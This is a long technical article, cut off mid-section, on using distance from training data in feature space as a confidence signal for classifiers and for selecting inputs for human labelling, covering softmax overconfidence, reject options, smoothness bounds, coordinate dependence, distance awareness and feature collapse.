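# Distance from training data as a confidence signal for classifiers, and its use in choosing what people should label

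## Why measure distance from the training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a photograph to one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers build one by fitting a model, usually a neural network, to training data, which consists of inputs whose correct classes people have already recorded. In use, the classifier also receives inputs unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of malware, where new families keep appearing, and self-driving cars, which go to new cities and drive in new weather. One way to notice such inputs is to measure how far each new input lies from the training examples. Operators trust the prediction less as that distance grows, and they send the most distant inputs to people for labelling.

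Most classifiers already output a confidence score, but a second measure is needed because of how that score is calculated.

### What softmax confidence compares

For $K$ classes, a network computes $K$ numbers $f_1, \dots, f_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

The highest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence.

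Softmax confidence only compares the known classes with one another, so it can be high for an input that belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs, which can confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. A photograph of a cat might produce logits of 9 for cat and 5 for dog, which gives a confidence of 0.98. The aeroplane might produce logits of 1 and −3. Both are far lower than for the cat, but the confidence is still 0.98, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases.

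Strange inputs often produce small gaps between the top logit and the others, but nothing guarantees it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common kind, eventually rises with distance. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are an affine function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$. As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it moves along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, $\alpha x$ eventually stays in one region. The logits are then $\alpha Vx + a$, so the gap between the top class and every other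 grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the softmax confidence tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two rows of $V$ are identical, and it covers almost every direction.

Hein and colleagues also tested this by scaling up random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle). Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when they forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, each of their four normally trained networks still had confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of it. Radial basis function networks become less confident far from the training data, because their logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples,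 every class gets a probability near $1/K$. A classifier can therefore avoid this overconfidence by including distance in its calculation.

In practice, extreme distance may be less of a problem than overlap, where a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to similar activations in its final layer. Pearce and colleagues argued this in 2021, according to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026). Overlap also affects distance measures, because the distance between two nearly identical activation vectors is small even when the inputs are very different.

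The difficulty remains in better networks. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of strong image classifiers, the median softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 exceeded 0.99999, which leaves very little room to tell inputs apart by confidence. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently, and found that accuracy did not reliably indicate how well 21 detection methods could pick out unfamiliar inputs.

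### Terms for unfamiliar inputs, and scores for detectors

Developers usually measure distance in feature space, the space of vectors that the network uses to represent its inputs. These vectors are often the activations of the last layer before the logits. If developers compared images pixel by pixel, moving a cat slightly to the left would put the new image far from the original.

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. OOD inputs can result from covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not; in the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Under semantic shift, inputs come from classes absent from training, so none of the available labels is correct.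 *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system that is deployed at night, when it may recognise familiar objects less well (covariate shift), or that encounters its first bicycle (semantic shift).

Papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently, which affects how their results should be read. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the ground that the classifier should handle them. Others call both these images and images of new classes OOD. The wider sense suits a distance score better, since images of a cat at night and of an aeroplane can both lie far from the training data.

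Even the wider sense of "out-of-distribution" has no sharp boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. Nothing in the data determines at which step the images stopped being in-distribution.

Researchers also distinguish between near and far OOD. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a wolf is near OOD and an aeroplane is far OOD. *COOkeD* defines the terms more exactly: near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also look substantially different, which makes them easier to detect.

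To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on inputs known to be familiar and inputs known to be unfamiliar. They usually summarize the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a distance score, AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones. The two measures should have separate names, out-of-distribution (OOD) AUROC and error AUROC, because a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

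A second measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. It can be poor even when AUROC looks respectable. When Hein and colleagues tested their normally trained CIFAR-10 network on photographs of house numbers, softmax confidence had an OOD AUROC of 0.85 but an FPR@95 of 0.78, meaning that nearly four in five house numbers passed. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and found an average FPR@95 above 60% for softmax confidence and other scores that use only the logits.

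### Unfamiliar, wrong, or worth a label

Three questions about an input are easily confused: whether it is unfamiliar, whether the prediction on it is wrong, and whether its label is worth paying for.

An unfamiliar image can be classified correctly and still be worth labelling. One of the brightened images of Guérin and colleagues is a cat at the strongest brightness, where the network's accuracy is only 38%. The network correctly predicts "cat", so a monitor that rejects the image as unfamiliar discards a correct prediction. The image may well be worth labelling anyway, depending on what inputs are expected in future. If a badly exposed camera is going to send thousands of such pictures, the next model needs labelled examples like this one. If the camera was faulty and has since been replaced, the label is almost useless.

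Mistakes on familiar inputs are the more dangerous mismatch. The same network misclassified an unaltered test image of a frog, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed that error. Guérin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, adopts their view that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Under semantic shift, however, an unfamiliar input does guarantee an error, because neither answer the cat-or-dog classifier can give is right for an aeroplane.

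A label is not necessarily useful for training just because the classifier is probably wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes regions where the classes truly overlap, for instance because the recorded features omit whatever would tell them apart. More training data from such a region does not make the model more accurate. A person with better information may still correct the individual answer, and in a hospital that could be reason enough to ask them.

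### Where the idea came from

Letting a classifier decline to answer is a practice older than modern neural networks. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow in 1957, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) related the rate of errors to the rate of refusals. Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of $c$ to a refusal. Answering has an expected loss of $1 - p_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely class, so the classifier should refuse whenever $p_{\max}$ falls below $1 - c$. For example, if $c = 0.2$, it answers only when $p_{\max}$ is at least 0.8.

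The rule is optimal when the probabilities are the true ones. The aeroplane's 0.98 is not a true probability, yet it exceeds the threshold. Pattern-recognition researchers came to treat this kind of error as a separate problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs on which the model cannot recover the right relation between features and label, and novelty rejection is for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. An older name for novelty rejection, in use by 1993, was "distance rejection".

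Chemists independently reached the same conclusion. They predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure, and they call the range of molecules for which a model's predictions hold its applicability domain. In *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator*, Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues (2004) at the drug company Merck ran cross-validation on 20 in-house sets of activity data to find what best predicted the size of the error. Predictions were best close to the training data, and two measures seemed useful, similarity to the nearest training molecule and the number of training molecules above a chosen similarity. These models predict a quantity rather than a class, but using distance as a confidence signal rests on the hope that the same holds for classifiers.

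In deep learning, the starting point was softmax confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found it badly misleading as a probability. A digit classifier given random noise had an average confidence of 91%. Softmax confidence worked much better for ranking predictions, because correct ones tended to score even higher. On CIFAR-10 its error AUROC was 0.93, and its OOD AUROC against photographs of scenes was 0.95. It did worse when the new data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text had an OOD AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which read more like newspaper prose. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls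 its baseline nontrivial to surpass. Li and colleagues (2025) still describe it as highly competitive. A distance score takes extra computation, so it is worth using only if it outperforms softmax confidence, which the classifier already outputs.

An early attempt to do so with distances inside the network had mixed success. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, took the $k$ training examples nearest to an input in feature space, gave each a weight that decays with distance, and computed the share of the weight that belongs to the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

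$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, y_j = \hat{y}} e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert h(x) - h(x_j) \rVert}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector of the input, and $x_j$ and $y_j$ are a neighbour and its label. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a version of the photograph task with 100 classes, the score had a lower error AUROC than the entropy of the softmax probabilities (0.79 against 0.83). The score was slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.84, after the researchers added a training objective that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, so most of the benefit came from reshaping the feature space.

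The formula also shares a weakness with softmax. If an input's distance from all $k$ neighbours increases by the same amount, its score doesn't change. An aeroplane whose neighbours are all cats scores a perfect 1 as "cat", however far away those cats are. $D$ therefore measures agreement among the neighbours more than distance from them. Later methods keep the distance itself. They include the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), which measures distance from the average of each class, and a family of scores called surprise adequacy, which software testers developed.

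### The order of the work

Applying the method to a real classifier starts with checking its assumptions, above all whether the classifier's errors are related to how unfamiliar the inputs are. The next steps are to choose the features, then the distance to compute in them, then a threshold beyond which a prediction goes to a person. That threshold is a guess until a test on labelled inputs shows that the classifier is wrong more often on distant ones. After that test, it makes sense to use the label budget, the number of inputs that people can label in a given period, and to retrain on the result. Retraining changes the features. Gupta and colleagues warn that updating a network can significantly alter the representations on which detectors rely, so the distances need to be recomputed and the threshold tested again for the new model.

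## What must be true for distance to indicate error

The case for trusting predictions near the training data rests on smoothness: inputs that are close together should usually have the same label. Suppose that for every class $y$ and any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')| \le L \, d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is the distance and the constant $L$ is the most by which the probability of a label can change per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. At distance $r$ from a training example, the probability of a label can differ from its value at that example by at most $Lr$. With $L = 0.2$, a distance of 0.5 allows a change of 0.1. A distance of 5 allows a change of 1, which is any change at all, since probabilities run from 0 to 1.

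Now suppose that 95% of inputs exactly like a certain training photograph are cats, and that the classifier predicts "cat" for a new input some distance away. The chance that this prediction is wrong then has the following limits:

| Distance from the training example | Largest change in probability | Possible chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0% to 15% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% to 45% |
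| 5 | 1 | 0% to 100% |

The upper limit rises with distance, but the lower limit falls to zero almost at once and stays there, so the input at distance 5 may be an obvious cat. Nearness can justify trust in a prediction, and distance removes that justification without showing that the prediction is wrong. Classifiers may well make more errors on distant inputs, but developers have to test this on labelled inputs for each classifier.

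### Where the argument fails

The first assumption is that labels vary smoothly in the space where developers measure distance. If every input has exactly one correct class, the probability of each class is either 0 or 1, and the smallest valid $L$ is $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the closest two inputs of different classes. This distance can be tiny. For example, "I would recommend this" and "I would not recommend this" differ by one word, but a classifier of product reviews should give them opposite labels. If $\delta$ is 0.1, $L$ is 10, and the bound is useless beyond a distance of 0.1. Since $L$ is a worst case, one such pair weakens the bound across the whole space, even if labels vary slowly almost everywhere else. In practice, nobody knows the true $L$, and developers can learn about it only in regions where they have labelled data.

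The features must also preserve relevant differences between inputs. They fail to do so when inputs of different classes overlap in feature space, which researchers call feature collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a related fault in networks trained on data from a single domain. Training compresses the features into the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain, so distance scores become less sensitive to such a change.

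The bound also assumes that the label probability at the training example is known, but the developer has only one recorded label. Several neighbours give a better estimate. The share of $k$ independent neighbours labelled "cat" has a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which is 0.5 for one neighbour and 0.1 for 25. But where data are sparse, finding 25 neighbours means looking further away, so $Lr$ grows as the standard error shrinks. Image data are especially sparse. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional spaces new points almost never fall within the region that the training points enclose. A classifier therefore has to extrapolate even to ordinary test images that look familiar to people.

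A stray training example can make its surroundings look well supported when they are not. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) improved several distance-based detectors by moving extreme feature vectors in the training set towards the centre, where most of the others lie. Wrong labels are another problem. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) examines detectors on classifiers trained with label noise and reports that the detectors have difficulty separating misclassified familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which it describes as an overlooked limitation.

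Even if the training labels are correct, the classifier may not have learned them. The bound concerns the true label, so it supports a prediction only if that prediction agrees with the labels nearby. The CIFAR-10 network of Guérin and colleagues misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and an input near one of these is close to the training data but also to a known mistake. Guérin and colleagues tried leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor that accepts an input only if its features fall within the range of the training features. This takes almost no extra effort, and on average over 54 test scenarios it slightly raised the share of errors that the monitor caught, from 0.75 to 0.77. The share of its alarms that were real errors stayed at 0.68.

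The labelling rule must not have changed since training. If a company decides that newsletters now count as spam, a newsletter from the training set still has a distance of zero, but its recorded label is out of date. No score computed from the inputs alone can detect this. Finally, nobody must have designed the input to resemble the training data, because a wrong prediction on such an input can have a low distance score.

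### Distance depends on the choice of coordinates

Changing a feature's units can change which inputs are closest to the training data, even though the features contain the same information and the correct labels stay the same. Suppose a training example lies at (0, 0), input A at (1, 0) and input B at (0, 2), so A is closer. If a developer records the first feature in millimetres instead of centimetres, A moves to (10, 0) and B becomes closer. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this kind of rescaling because it divides by how much the training data vary in each direction. It does not correct for nonlinear changes, such as taking the logarithm of a feature.

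Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed how serious the problem is for probability density, which measures how thickly the data lie around a point. Their result matters for distance because the usual distance scores are closely related to density. Mahalanobis distance is what remains of the log-density of a Gaussian after dropping constants, and the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is large where the density is low. If $f$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the density in the new coordinates is

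$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

The right choice of stretching can produce any ranking of points by density. For any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that changes only one coordinate and stretches it by $p_X(x)/s(x)$ at each point. Dividing the original density by this factor gives a new density of $p_X(x) \cdot s(x)/p_X(x) = s(x)$. Even if the distribution as a whole must stay the same, for example a standard Gaussian, in two or more dimensions there is always a map that exchanges the densities of a typical point and an outlier.

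They also give an example in ordinary pixel colours. Almost all the pixels in their picture are black, and anyone would pick out the few white ones as odd. But the black shades span a thousand times the volume of colour space that the white shades do, so the two groups have equal density. A density threshold therefore accepts the white pixels and flags only a rare dark grey.

Nobody would choose most of these maps by accident, and Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector. Their proofs therefore leave open how often density and distance work on the features that developers use, but they rule out a general guarantee, even for a perfect model of the training data. Developers need some prior reason to think that the chosen coordinates stretch the space in the directions that matter. Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 breeds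 of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A density model that captures each breed's frequency would typically rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which is useless for detecting other animals.

Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. But the second density has to describe where unfamiliar inputs are, which requires a guess. A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows the benefit of guessing correctly. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Distance from the training mean, $|x|$, has an out-of-distribution (OOD) AUROC of 0.86. The ratio of the two densities rises steadily with $x$, so it ranks inputs by $x$ itself, which gives 0.92. Distance does worse because it also flags inputs near −3, where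 unfamiliar inputs almost never occur. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend such ratios as a principled method rather than a mere patch for density scores. A plain distance score requires no explicit guess about unfamiliar inputs, but choosing its features and scaling has the effect of making one.

### Distance awareness and what its optimality result proves

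Some researchers have tried to build distance into the classifier's own confidence. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a classifier distance aware if some summary of its output, such as the entropy of its probabilities, has the form

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big), \qquad d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

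Here $v$ is a monotonic function, $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ is the part of the input space from which the training data come, and the expectation is over inputs $x'$ from that part. The distance must be "suitable", which for sentences might mean that it reflects similarity of meaning. An ordinary softmax classifier does not meet the condition, since its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes.

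The definition uses the average squared distance to the training data, which can be misleading. Suppose the data form two tight clusters on a line, at −10 and 10. The average squared distance is 200 at the centre of either cluster but only 100 at the empty midpoint, so the definition treats the midpoint as closer to the training data than either cluster. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of the paper, drops the square, and the midpoint then ties with the clusters. The method itself does better than the definition because its output layer is a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty shrinks only near individual training examples. The midpoint therefore gets nearly the maximum uncertainty.

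The argument for distance awareness is a minimax result, meaning that it finds the prediction whose worst case is least bad. Liu and colleagues assume that a classifier can learn the label probabilities inside $\mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}}$ and that outside it they could be anything. They measure loss with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over the classes. If a classifier predicts $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and the correct class is $k$, the loss is

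$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^2 + 1 - 2p_k$$

In the worst case, the correct class is the one with the lowest predicted probability. Giving all $K$ classes equal probability produces a loss of $1 - 1/K$ whichever class is correct. Any other prediction has a larger sum of squares and a smaller lowest probability, so its worst-case loss is higher. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a prediction of 0.98 and 0.02 has a worst-case loss of 1.92, while a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.5. The best strategy is therefore to use the model's prediction inside the training domain and give every class equal probability outside it. When it is uncertain whether an input is inside the domain, the strategy averages the two predictions, weighting the model's by the probability that the input is inside.

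This proves that a classifier should not be confident far from the data if the labels there could be anything. It does not prove that they could be anything, or that errors increase with distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 version that the uniform prediction is conservative. Their example is a pickup truck shown to a classifier trained to recognize trucks, where "truck" is a sensible answer. The uniform prediction would also be conservative for the brightened CIFAR-10 images described earlier, which are an example of covariate shift. At the strongest brightness, the network was still right 38% of the time, while equal probabilities over the ten classes would have put its confidence at 10%.

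The step from this result to distance is also informal. The optimal strategy depends on the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, which the theorem assumes is available. Liu and colleagues reason that estimating this probability requires a good notion of distance from the training data, so they call distance awareness a necessary condition. But the theorem does not specify which distance to use, and the coordinate examples show that the choice can reverse the ranking.

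For distances between feature vectors to be meaningful, Liu and colleagues require the network $h$ to roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$a \, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le b \, d(x, x')$$

The upper limit prevents meaningless changes in an input from moving its features far, and the lower limit prevents collapse. The lower limit also extends the smoothness argument to feature space, because if a label's probability changes by at most $L$ per unit of input distance, it changes by at most $L/a$ per unit of feature distance.

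In networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, developers can guarantee a value of $a$ by limiting how strongly the corrections vary. If each correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between two inputs, then $a = (1 - \alpha)^m$ for $m$ blocks. The guarantee weakens quickly as blocks are added. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, $a$ is about 0.001, so an $L$ of 0.2 becomes about 200 and the bound is uninformative beyond a feature distance of 0.005. Real networks may preserve distances much better than the guarantee implies. A very small $\alpha$ strengthens the guarantee but restricts what the network can learn. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable, since networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions.

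### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A classifier may not learn differences that its task does not require. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network had no dog class, so its predictions on dogs were always wrong, even when the distance was low.

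To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet with three collections of unfamiliar images: new object classes, textures, and plants and animals. For each network and collection, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones, then tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections.

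Li and colleagues treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no detector using those features can remove, which is slightly too strong. The oracle can only draw flat boundaries, and a curved boundary, such as the one Mahalanobis distance draws, could in principle separate some inputs that a flat one cannot. But a detector that has never seen the unfamiliar images is unlikely to find the right curve, so the oracle is still a useful estimate of how much information the features contain.

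Some of the remaining error comes from directions in feature space that are irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so deviations in many irrelevant directions can hide those in the few that matter. Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar images together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. The AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

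A developer could not have obtained this gain, because choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images. The best directions also differ from one kind of unfamiliar image to another. In one of the transformers, using the 32 directions that best revealed new object classes made textures, plants and animals harder to detect. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only the training data, but they improved the transformers' detection little or made it worse.

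Modelling the training data more accurately does not always make distance better at detecting new classes. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by the covariance of the training features, a matrix recording how they vary together. Li and colleagues gradually replaced this matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves every direction unscaled. As they did so, the model fitted ImageNet features steadily less well but detected new object classes steadily better.

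Detection improved slowly as models got larger. Li and colleagues compared twelve models, the largest being ViT-G/14 DINOv2, trained on internet-scale image collections. Even with this model's features, the oracle's AUROC on new object classes was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector's was lower still.

They conclude that a feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are unusual for the training set, when the user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution. They consider the most natural remedy to be training the classifier with an extra class for "anything else", but this works only if the examples in that class resemble later inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it failed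 on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues object to the goal itself and want designers to judge monitors by the errors they catch. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong, so the same photograph can be in scope for one network and out of scope for another. This definition avoids having to decide where a distribution ends. *ImageNet-OOD* describes the field as divided over what to detect, with earlier work aimed at detecting new classes and more recent work arguing for detecting failures.

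Guérin and colleagues tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for detecting errors by simulating a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They paired each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar sets and used two networks for every pair. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes, altered images or images manipulated to cause mistakes. Even when the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered or manipulated, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

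The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses depends heavily on how common those inputs are. It can catch most errors on a balanced benchmark but miss most of them in a system where new classes are rare. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs and on every input from a new class. In a test with 10,000 of each, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. In deployment, perhaps only 100 inputs in 10,000 come from new classes. The classifier then makes 100 errors on those and 495 on the other 9,900, so the same detector catches 17%.

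Standard OOD tests miss this problem because they implicitly treat the classifier as right about every familiar input that the detector accepts (*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, 2023). Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were scored on catching errors or unfamiliar inputs. The monitor that caught the largest share of errors did not catch the largest share of unfamiliar inputs, so a developer who chose by OOD score could easily have picked one that missed more errors.

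### The best reply for distance methods

Distance can be a useful confidence signal without being a perfect detector. When an input has no similar training examples, the classifier's past accuracy gives little reason to trust its answer, and that may be enough reason to ask a person. If the answer turns out to be correct, the person has lost only a few minutes. On this view, distance is useful as long as errors are common enough among distant inputs to justify the labour, and other methods can look for errors among close ones. This is compatible with the argument of Guérin and colleagues, who note that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs can serve as error detectors without modification, so only the test has to change.

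A second reply is that the experiment with dogs shows a weakness of the features more than of distance, which can work better when the network keeps more information. Liu and colleagues built a network that combines a distance-aware output layer, a Gaussian process, with limits on how strongly the residual corrections vary. They tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.153 for an ordinary network, 0.090 for the new one and 0.087 for an ensemble of ten networks. Without the limits, the new network's gap was 0.175, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, so here the distance-aware output layer helped only when the features preserved distance too. Li and colleagues also find that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, but they say it does not solve the underlying problem.

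Some apparent failures of distance are faults in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a response to Li and colleagues, investigates a detector that had an OOD AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than chance. The benchmark counted memos as unfamiliar, but the detector was right to rate them as familiar, because the network had trained on memos and they were still in the data that defined what was familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance.

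Balachandran presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism, and the corrected tests still support part of it. When résumés, forms and scientific documents were each used as the unfamiliar class, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.91, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar class scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The gap was larger for a set of newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where every detector without such labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the linear classifier scored 0.88. Much of the information the detectors missed was therefore present in what the network computed, but they had no labels to identify which directions to use. People who label distant inputs gradually supply the examples needed to find those directions, though Li and colleagues' results suggest that directions learned from one kind of unfamiliar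 input may not help with the next.

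## Choosing the features in which to measure

Good features for measuring distance preserve the differences between inputs that matter and discard the rest. No choice does both perfectly. Pixels preserve every difference, including irrelevant ones such as where in the frame a cat is sitting. A classifier's last hidden layer, just before the logits, preserves little beyond what separates the known classes. Developers can also use earlier layers, several layers together, or a separate encoder, which is a network already trained on a large, general dataset to turn inputs into vectors.

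| Features | What they preserve | What they discard | Cost | When to prefer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Everything recorded | Nothing, so irrelevant differences can dominate | No network, but slow comparisons for large inputs | A few measurements in meaningful units |
| Last hidden layer | Differences between known classes | Many differences within a class | Almost none, since the classifier already computes it | As the default, especially for new classes |
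| An earlier layer | Texture, colour and more variation within classes | Less, but its features may not yet separate the classes | Larger vectors | When the last layer has lost too much |
| Several layers | Both class differences and finer detail | Less than either layer alone | More numbers to store and more statistics to estimate | When image quality may change as well as content |
| Separate encoder | Differences that mattered in its own broad training | How the classifier itself represents the input | A second network to run on every input | When training data are few or the classifier is weak |

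Measuring distance between raw inputs works when each input is a dozen laboratory measurements, but *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Networks partly solve this problem by learning which differences matter, though they can also learn to ignore too many of them.

### How feature collapse happens

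*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) gives the example of a mouse shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. During training, the loss falls as the gap between the correct logit and the other one grows. The network can widen this gap by moving the features of cats away from those of dogs, and by shrinking variation among cats that doesn't help distinguish them from dogs, such as pose or coat colour. The loss keeps falling even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the probability of the correct class can still move closer to 1. The shrinking therefore continues, and the features of each class gather around their mean, which researchers call neural collapse.

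The mouse has a bare tail, but bare tails never helped to separate cats from dogs, so the network had no reason to represent them. If it represents only ears and whiskers, the mouse may look like a cat. In a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the features of the two animals differ by

$$W(x_{\text{mouse}} - x_{\text{cat}})$$

which is zero if $W$ ignores every direction in which they differ. The mouse then lands exactly on the cat, and no distance computed from these features can separate them. This is feature collapse.

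Neural collapse makes feature collapse more likely but does not guarantee it. An aeroplane's features might still fall in the empty space between two tight clusters, where a distance score would easily detect the aeroplane. Test accuracy does not show whether feature collapse has occurred. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with a toy problem on which a network with collapsed features classified as well as one without them.

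Developers can look for neural collapse directly. Jimenez and Katzfuss compute the share of the variance in a layer that lies within classes,

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T)}$$

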